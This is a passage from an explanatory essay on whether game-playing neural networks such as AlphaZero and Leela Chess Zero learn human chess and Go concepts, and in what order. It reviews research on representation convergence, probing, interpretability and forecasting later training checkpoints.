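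To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the items so that, for example, pictures no longer go with their own captions, and recalculate the best score many times. This gives a threshold $c$ that unrelated representations rarely exceed. The corrected score is

$$\max\left(\frac{\text{score} - c}{1 - c},\; 0\right)$$

With a threshold of 0.25, a raw score of 0.30 becomes about 0.07. This correction removed most of the convergence from measures that compare representations as a whole. Agreement about nearest neighbours remained, but not about the distances to them.

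*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this contrast mixes up two questions. Measures of the whole representation had depended on exact distances or similarities, while the neighbour measure depended only on which items were close. The paper therefore introduces a whole-representation measure that does not compare exact distances. For each network, it connects all the items using the shortest possible set of links, then counts how many links two networks share. This overlap generally increased with the networks' capacity, even after the correction. When the lengths of the shared links also had to match, agreement fell and the trend flattened.

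Current evidence suggests that more capable networks are increasingly alike in which things they represent as related, but much less so in how closely related they represent them to be. This could happen if the networks had many concepts in common but devoted different shares of their representations to them. Lampinen and colleagues found that those shares depend on how easy a feature is and when the network learned it, so exact distances between representations may be poor evidence of which concepts a network has.

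Other papers question what any such score can show. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similar internal structure isn't enough to show that two models represent the same thing, because a network's internal state may only be correlated with what researchers think it represents. KataGo's concept of a safe group, which fails for rings, is one example. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) adds that researchers haven't agreed on what the representations are supposed to converge to.

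The strongest recent theoretical case for convergence comes from Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, who start from the idea that harder tasks have fewer solutions. They compare two networks whose representations match at two neighbouring layers once a linear transformation (plus a constant shift) has converted one into the other. Under certain conditions, individual units in the first of those layers must then match as well. If the layer has $d$ units and the task can't be solved with fewer than $m$ of them doing useful nonlinear work, the share that matches is at least

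$$\frac{m}{d}$$

If a layer has 100 units and the task needs 80, at least 80% must match. A second set of theorems shows that for minimal solutions to hard enough tasks, a match at the final layer implies a match at every earlier layer.

This goes further than the natural latents theorem, because it concerns individual units and not just the information they contain. But it applies only to networks with little or no spare capacity that already match at the end. Two AlphaZero runs might come close to this, although the runs that settled on different replies to the Ruy Lopez didn't match exactly even in their outputs. A grandmaster and AlphaZero are much further apart, because they choose different moves and people learn chess with brains that also do many other things.

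All of this evidence is compatible with machines converging on concepts that people don't have. To show that they converge on human ones, researchers have to include people in the comparison. In one encouraging example, Huh and colleagues report that the distances between colours that language models learn from text alone resemble the distances that people perceive. But they also warn that many developers set out to imitate human reasoning, which could make AI systems look more human than modelling the world requires.

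### Are natural abstractions learned early?

Learning order would be more informative if networks tended to learn natural abstractions first. They plausibly do, because a natural latent can be recovered from several parts of the input, which gives a network several ways to learn it. In the linear network that Saxe and colleagues analysed, a quantity that can be read equally well from four inputs produces a pattern twice as strong as one that can be read from a single input, so the network learns it in about half the time. Natural latents should also be useful for many predictions, so more of the training signal would strengthen them.

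If so, the concepts an agent learned early would be the ones it was most likely to share with other learners. Some findings about networks suggest this. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), a survey, reports that the lower layers of separately trained networks settle early into similar representations, while higher layers keep changing. It also reports that networks trained with and without human labels have similar middle layers but different final ones. In *Embodied Representation Alignment with Mirror Neurons* (2025), a model that learned to recognise actions and another that learned to perform them quickly became more alike at the start of training.

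Comparisons with people give less consistent results. *Alignment between Brains and AI* (2025) found that similarity to brain activity rose throughout training in every layer of its vision models. In the middle layers of its language models, it rose during the first 10% of training and then fell moderately. The language-model result fits the idea that early learning is the most widely shared, but similarity to brain activity doesn't directly measure shared concepts, and none of these studies tested whether what networks learned first were natural latents.

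There is also evidence against a fixed order. Chan and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Chughtai, Chan and Nanda in which networks learned to combine elements of mathematical groups. Networks with the same design, trained on the same sequence of data, learned different representations in different orders.

No published experiment appears to have tested directly whether learners acquire natural abstractions earlier than other concepts. A simple test could use artificial data with several hidden quantities, each recoverable from a different number of inputs. Researchers would have to make every quantity equally useful for the task. Otherwise, they couldn't tell whether a network learned one early because it was easy to recover or because it was useful. In chess, they could measure how reliably each concept on McGrath and colleagues' list can be recovered from different parts of a game, then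 compare that with when the concept appeared in AlphaZero.

Evidence from Go suggests that any relationship between learning order and final concepts will have exceptions. AlphaGo Zero seems to share the human concept of a ladder, which it learned late. It learned the basics of group safety much earlier, yet KataGo, a program trained in much the same way, ended up with a concept of a safe group that differs from the human one.

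## Does a human-like path make an agent easier to interpret or predict?

An agent could finish training with many human concepts and still be hard to understand if people can't find those concepts or can't tell when the agent will act on them. Chris Olah, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, has suggested that the difficulty depends on how capable a network is, according to Evan Hubinger's 2019 post *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*. Hubinger warned that the post was an interpretation of Olah's views.

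### Olah's curve

Very simple models are easy to interpret. In a linear regression, each coefficient shows how much one input counts. Somewhat stronger models are harder to interpret, and Olah's explanation was that they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need, so they rely on confused approximations. With more capacity, the concepts become crisper. Olah had found InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, easier to interpret than the weaker AlexNet. He expected this improvement to continue until roughly human-level performance. Beyond that point, he expected concepts to stay crisp but become "quite alien", making models harder to interpret again.

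The curve compares different models, but it may also apply to the checkpoints of a single agent. An agent that learns by self-play passes through human strength as it improves, so it might be easiest to interpret at about the time it plays like a person. Human-like checkpoints would then indicate that the agent was close to that point, but would not predict how easy it would be to interpret later.

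There is little evidence for the curve. In the discussion *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda doubts that the dip exists in language models. The smallest, one-layer models are easier to interpret than large ones, which is the opposite of what Olah found in image networks. Olah replied that he had drawn the curve for a talk in about 2017 as a vague intuition, and that people shouldn't take it too seriously.

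He still thought that image networks sometimes become harder to understand and then easier, but he listed several possible reasons. Small networks may memorise their training examples, or store many features in the same few neurons (superposition). The pattern may also be specific to vision. These explanations lead to different predictions. If small networks are confusing mainly because their features share neurons, adding neurons should make them clearer, and reaching human level need not make any particular difference.

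A commenter in the same discussion linked a later paper, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. It tested nine networks with human participants and found none easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1.

### Six concepts, from early layers to late ones

Lomasov and colleagues report the chess result that looks most like the falling end of Olah's curve. They probed four layers of an 18-layer network, which plays at grandmaster level without search, for six human concepts, including control of the centre and knight outposts. Probe accuracy reached 85% in the early layers but had typically dropped to between 50% and 65% by layer 15. The researchers conclude that the deeper layers drift towards "alien representations" even though those layers are responsible for the network's playing strength.

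The decline from layer 2 to layer 15 can't show that the network lost human concepts as it trained, because both layers belong to the same finished network. It describes how that network processes a position as it passes through the layers on the way to a move. To find out whether training had removed a concept, the researchers would have had to probe the same layer at several checkpoints.

An experiment on Maia-3, the network that imitates human players, shows that depth can change with no training at all. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* removed each attention head (a component that moves information between squares) in turn and measured how much the network's score for a given move changed. If $m_\ell$ is the total change from removing the heads in layer $\ell$, the average depth of the computation is

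$$\text{depth} = \frac{\sum_\ell \ell\, m_\ell}{\sum_\ell m_\ell}$$

The average depth counts each layer in proportion to its effect. If layer 2 had an effect of 3 and layer 6 an effect of 1, the average would be 3, and with equal effects it would be 4. In an eight-layer network whose weights stayed the same, raising the Elo setting from 700 to 2500 moved the average 0.88 layers deeper for knight moves that attack the king and queen at once.

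The network that Lomasov and colleagues studied is also a poor stand-in for AlphaZero, because it learned from Stockfish's evaluations rather than from self-play. Any human concepts in it may have come from Stockfish's human programmers through those evaluations.

The choice of which activations to probe may also explain part of the decline. Two of the three probing methods read only the activations at the point where the network receives a candidate move and rates it. Two of the six concepts are pawn advances on particular files, so a probe might detect them in an early layer simply because that layer represents the move it received. By layer 15, the activations at that point have to represent a rating of the move, and may no longer represent its details. The third method read the activations for the whole position and also found a decline. But its accuracy on standard positions was only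 57% to 67%, perhaps because each layer had about 80,000 activations and the probe had at most 1,500 positions to learn from.

As with AlphaZero's falling probe scores, even if a linear probe really does read a concept less accurately, that doesn't necessarily mean the concept has disappeared. Lomasov and colleagues didn't test this by damaging a concept in an early layer and checking whether the network's moves changed.

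The researchers' other experiment casts more doubt on the claim that the network shares human concepts. In Chess960, the pieces on the back row start in a random arrangement, which makes memorised openings useless. When probes trained on standard chess were tested on Chess960, their accuracy for knight outposts fell from 84% to 72%. The network may represent something that matches a knight outpost only in familiar positions, much as KataGo's concept of a safe group matches the human one until the group forms a ring. The drop could also come from the probes, since they were trained only on standard positions.

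### When a familiar preference overrides look-ahead

Tracing a network's computation can provide stronger evidence than probing, because researchers change one step and see whether the network's move changes. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* did this for a 15-layer Leela Chess Zero network. The researchers first passed each layer's activations to the output stage, skipping the remaining layers, to see which move the network would have chosen at that point. The network's Elo rose from 351 with no layers to 2268 with all 15.

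As a fully trained network processed one chess puzzle, its preferred move changed across layers from a queen move to a greedy capture, then a check, then a quiet rook move, and finally the correct knight sacrifice. This resembles a beginner becoming an expert, but the network was not learning at the time. A human-looking sequence of ideas can therefore appear across layers whatever order the network learned them in.

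The researchers collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer of the network chose the correct move but the final output did not. Look-ahead still seemed to work in these puzzles. A probe could read the player's next move in the winning line with up to 79% accuracy, and damaging the connection that carried this information made the correct move less likely. In 97% of the puzzles, the network's value estimate was higher after the correct move than after the one it chose.

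A preference for safe play seems to override the solution. The late layers give more weight to protecting the network's own king and reducing the opponent's threats. Of the lost solutions, 87% involved a sacrifice, and the network usually replaced them with quiet moves. To test this explanation, the researchers altered the activations in a late layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. It then found the correct move in 71.7% of these puzzles. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the change led the network to solve 519 that it had previously failed and to fail 129 that it had previously solved, so the preference for safety sometimes helps it solve puzzles.

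Chess players know all the concepts in this explanation, but someone who had found threats, king safety and sacrifices in the network would still have predicted many of its moves wrongly. Nearly half of the lost solutions lead to checkmate, and a person who had seen a forced mate would play it. The network has the relevant human concepts but weighs them differently from people, and learning order does little to predict those weights. AlphaZero learned to value material before king safety, as people do, but we can't infer from that order how heavily the fully trained network will weigh king safety against a winning sacrifice.

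Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, reached a similar diagnosis in another Leela network using a different method. They trained simplified replacements for the network's layers, in which only a few of many possible features are active at a time. Researchers can then label each feature and follow its effects through the network. Three chess players rated, from 1 to 5, how consistently features and neurons responded to the same kind of thing. Two types of replacement feature averaged 4.15 and 3.73, while the network's own neurons averaged 2.05.

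The researchers also checked some of their labels against explicit chess rules. The feature for an enemy knight was active only on enemy knights. Labels for tactical ideas fitted less well. One feature was labelled as a threat of checkmate by the enemy queen. The rule for such a threat was satisfied in 67% of the cases where the feature was active, but the feature was active in only 10% of the cases that satisfied the rule. It may represent a narrower idea than its label suggests.

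In the position Lin and colleagues studied most closely, White can checkmate immediately by capturing a pawn with the queen. The network gave this move a probability of 29% and gave a different capture 36%. The trace led to a feature that detects White's own pawn on g2, which has no obvious connection to the checkmate. Removing that feature's contribution raised the probability of the checkmating move to 91%, and taking the pawn off the board raised it to 92%. They conclude that the network had overvalued its defensive needs.

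These experiments are good evidence that researchers can find causes of a chess network's mistakes and describe them in human terms. The detailed trace covers only one position, though, and some features remained uninterpretable. Both papers mainly study the policy without tree search. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, the full program recovered the lost solutions with enough search, so its behaviour differs from what you would expect from a trace of the network alone.

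### Explaining an engine's move in words

For most chess players, interpreting an engine means understanding why it prefers one move to another. Press and Golubev tested how well language models can explain this for Stockfish 18. They took 100 positions from master-level games in which the best move kept a modest advantage and an alternative lost it. Each model was given four positions that could arise after the best move and four that could arise after the alternative. It had to tell the two groups apart by writing motifs, short programs that check whether a chess idea is present.

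A motif can fit these examples for a trivial reason. In one case, "Black has a pawn on d6" was true in the good positions and false in the bad ones, but it had little to do with the advantage. Press and Golubev therefore tested each motif on 24 new positions. Eight came from the best move and eight from the alternative. The last eight were near misses, which began with the best move and then lost the advantage through a later mistake. The motif's score was the lowest of its three accuracies:

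$$\text{score} = \min(\text{accuracy}_{\text{good}},\ \text{accuracy}_{\text{bad}},\ \text{accuracy}_{\text{near miss}})$$

Press and Golubev tested eight models, which averaged between 3% and 17% when asked directly. They then had each model build a collection of general motifs over 100 attempts, keeping those that were more common in winning positions than in losing ones and didn't overlap too much with the rest. Choosing motifs from this collection raised the averages to between 17% and 30%. Fable 5 scored lowest when asked directly and highest with this procedure.

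Even 30% is below the roughly 35% that a program would average by answering yes or no at random, since it would get about half of each group right. The motifs did worse because they tend to give the same answer for similar boards. A motif that correctly accepts the good positions often accepts the near misses too, and then scores close to zero.

The improvement was less clear in chess players' judgments than in the scores. Fifteen titled players compared pairs of explanations without knowing how the models had produced them, and preferred those from the discovery procedure in 59.9% of 232 choices. The 95% confidence interval runs from 48.5% to 70.9%, so the players may have had no preference. Two players who judged the same pair agreed only 63% of the time.

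Press and Golubev also used probes for 21 concepts in Leela's network to choose what a language model should write about. With Fable 5, this method scored 5.1%, compared with 3.1% for asking the model directly. Translating the commentary into programs may have lowered its score, but the result suggests that knowing which familiar concepts are present in a position does little to explain why one move is better than another.

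The study tests whether an idea generalises to new positions, not whether Stockfish uses it. An idea that generalises could help a player without revealing anything about how the engine reached its decision.

### Finding shared concepts

No study appears to have tested whether agents that learned in a human-like order are easier to interpret than agents that did not. How much such an order would help probably depends on whether researchers want to find concepts that the agent shares with people, find concepts that only the agent has, or predict what the agent will do.

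When an agent and humans share concepts, a human-like learning order is convenient for interpretation but mostly unnecessary. It suggests which probes to try and roughly when each should begin to succeed, but researchers can run the same probes on the final network without knowing its history. Checkpoints are more useful than a human-like order for locating a concept in the network. If king safety becomes measurable between two checkpoints, researchers can look for it among the activations that changed in that interval. This works just as well if the concept appeared at a stage when no human would have learned it.

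*Position* (2026) makes a broader case for studying training, because an explanation of the training process applies to every network the process produces rather than to just one. If researchers understood why self-play leads to an early concept of material, they would have a reason to expect that concept in the next agent too.

However, the point at which a concept appears in a model's output can be misleading. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) points out that a language model's output can improve because its internal representations have changed, or because its final stage has become better at using existing ones. The delay between representing information and using it in the output is largest early in training. In small models, changing the final stage's learning speed affected when a distinction appeared in the output, but hardly affected the model's final performance.

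The best evidence that AlphaZero learned material before king safety comes from its value output early in training. Some of the gap in timing could therefore reflect when the value output began to use each concept, rather than when AlphaZero learned it. Probe scores don't depend on the output stage, but they can't show when AlphaZero learned material.

### Finding machine-only concepts

Saved checkpoints are most useful for finding concepts that people lack. Hubinger describes "model diffing", a systematic comparison of two models' high-level concepts, and suggests using it to track how a model changes during training. Finding a concept this way requires an earlier checkpoint that lacks it and a later one that has it. Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero's late checkpoints this way.

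The method doesn't require the agent's path to resemble a human one. Suppose a Go program learned some unknown strategic idea in its first hour and ladders only in its last. Researchers could still compare the versions from just before and just after it learned that idea, even if they had no name for anything the program learned in between.

A human-like path would help researchers separate ideas people already know from new ones. If a checkpoint had learned roughly what strong human players know, whatever the agent learned afterwards would probably be new to people. The imagined Go program would learn ladders late, even though every human player knows them, so researchers would need another way to tell which of its ideas are new.

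Comparing checkpoints can also miss a concept that grows gradually over most of training, because no two neighbouring checkpoints will differ much in it. A concept that forms before the first saved checkpoint can be missed too, because there is no earlier version to compare. Tools like the replacement layers that Lin and colleagues used don't need an earlier version, and can pick out features that match no human concept. But a feature that nobody can describe might be a machine-only concept, a mixture of several known concepts, or an error in the replacement. Checking when the feature appeared, and what the agent became able to do at that point, could help distinguish these possibilities.

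### Forecasting a later checkpoint

*Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) studies how to predict what a trained agent will do next, such as whether it will turn left within five seconds. It compares forecasts based on the agent's internal state with forecasts from a simulation. Neither method requires knowing how the agent learned.

A learning path would matter more for predicting what an agent will do after further training. The closest tests concern language models that learn from rewards for answers a program can check, such as solutions to maths problems. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, found that the models' weights and output probabilities changed along nearly straight lines during this kind of training. They could therefore estimate a later output from two earlier checkpoints:

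$$\mathbf{l}_{t'} = \mathbf{l}_{t_0} + \frac{t' - t_0}{t_1 - t_0}\,(\mathbf{l}_{t_1} - \mathbf{l}_{t_0})$$

Here $\mathbf{l}_t$ is the scores the model gives to possible next tokens after $t$ training steps. If one token's score is 1.0 at the start and 1.4 after 300 steps, the forecast for step 900 is 2.2.

Applying the same calculation to the weights produces a complete model. When it was predicted from checkpoints at the start and step 300, the model's results on a mathematics test improved up to about predicted step 900 and then got worse, because small errors in the direction of change grow with distance. *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) describes a similar method that extends a single main direction of change for each block of weights.

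These results mainly measure performance, which is a loose test of a forecast. When Wang and colleagues extrapolated outputs, the predicted model solved 44.6% of the problems on one test, compared with 41.9% for the model that had gone through the training. The gain is useful for improving a model, but it is an error in the forecast. Two models with the same score could also solve different problems.

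AlphaZero's development would probably be harder to extrapolate, because it learned openings in a burst and reversed some of its early preferences. A linear extrapolation from two poorly chosen checkpoints would miss both the burst and the reversals.

Other training runs can be a better guide to what a model will improve at than general measures of difficulty. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (Duan, 2026) examined 18 language models that different groups had trained further from two starting models, to predict which rarely solved maths problems each would get better at. Gains in one existing run had an average correlation with gains in a new run of 0.52 for one starting model and 0.34 for the other. For a combination of signals available before training, such as how often the starting model already solved the problem, the correlations were only 0.33 and 0.17. But the average gains from the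 two starting models had a correlation of just 0.25 with each other.

One run of AlphaZero should be a better guide to another run's later development than the progress of human players, who start from a very different place. That guide would still fail sometimes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that separate runs generally develop in similar ways, but that some differ substantially.

An internal change can sometimes predict when a new ability will appear. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small language models that differed only in their random seeds. Each eventually learned to continue a repeated sequence by copying it. This ability depends on a component that looks back at the previous token. The time at which that component formed predicted when copying would appear, typically 975 steps in advance, with a rank correlation of 0.977. The slight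 improvement in copying before the sudden jump gave almost no information about when the jump would happen.

To use this method, researchers need to know how the component and the ability are connected. Howe designed an artificial language in which looking back was useful for a reason other than copying, and the component formed in all ten models that had no way of learning to copy. For AlphaZero, researchers have a plausible sequence of concepts, but they don't know what a concept such as king safety depends on inside the network.

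Hofmann and Mäder (2026), in *When does a network's training history predict its future learning*, compared how well small networks' training histories and current states predict their future learning. In one experiment, they predicted how quickly a network would learn a new task. Adding its training history to detailed measurements of its current state made the average forecast 21% worse, though with only six test histories they could have detected only a large benefit.

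Their second experiment covered 1,560 training runs of up to 240 passes through the data. After 12 passes, a model that used the history so far predicted the final error 30% more accurately than assuming the current error would stay the same. After 48 passes, this advantage had disappeared. If agents trained by self-play are similar, the early learning order would be most useful while the agent is weak, and would add little once researchers could test a strong checkpoint directly.

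No published test appears to use the early checkpoints of a self-play game agent to forecast the moves of a later one. Leela's saved networks would suit such a test. Researchers could choose positions where an early network rates several moves about equally, predict which move a much later network will rate highest, and score the predictions on positions they had not used to build the forecast.

The test would need a demanding baseline, because self-play already offers a way to predict later policies. Training shifts the policy towards the moves that tree search selects, so a deeper search with the early network gives a reasonable guess at what a later policy will choose. The guess can be wrong, as in the puzzles where Leela's network lost the solution. There, the search used in training put 93% of its visits on the correct move, yet the trained policy preferred a different move.

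Researchers could then add the moves that strong human players choose in the same positions and see whether the forecast improves. If it improved more for agents that had learned in a human-like order than for equally strong agents that had not, the human-like path would have made the first group easier to predict.
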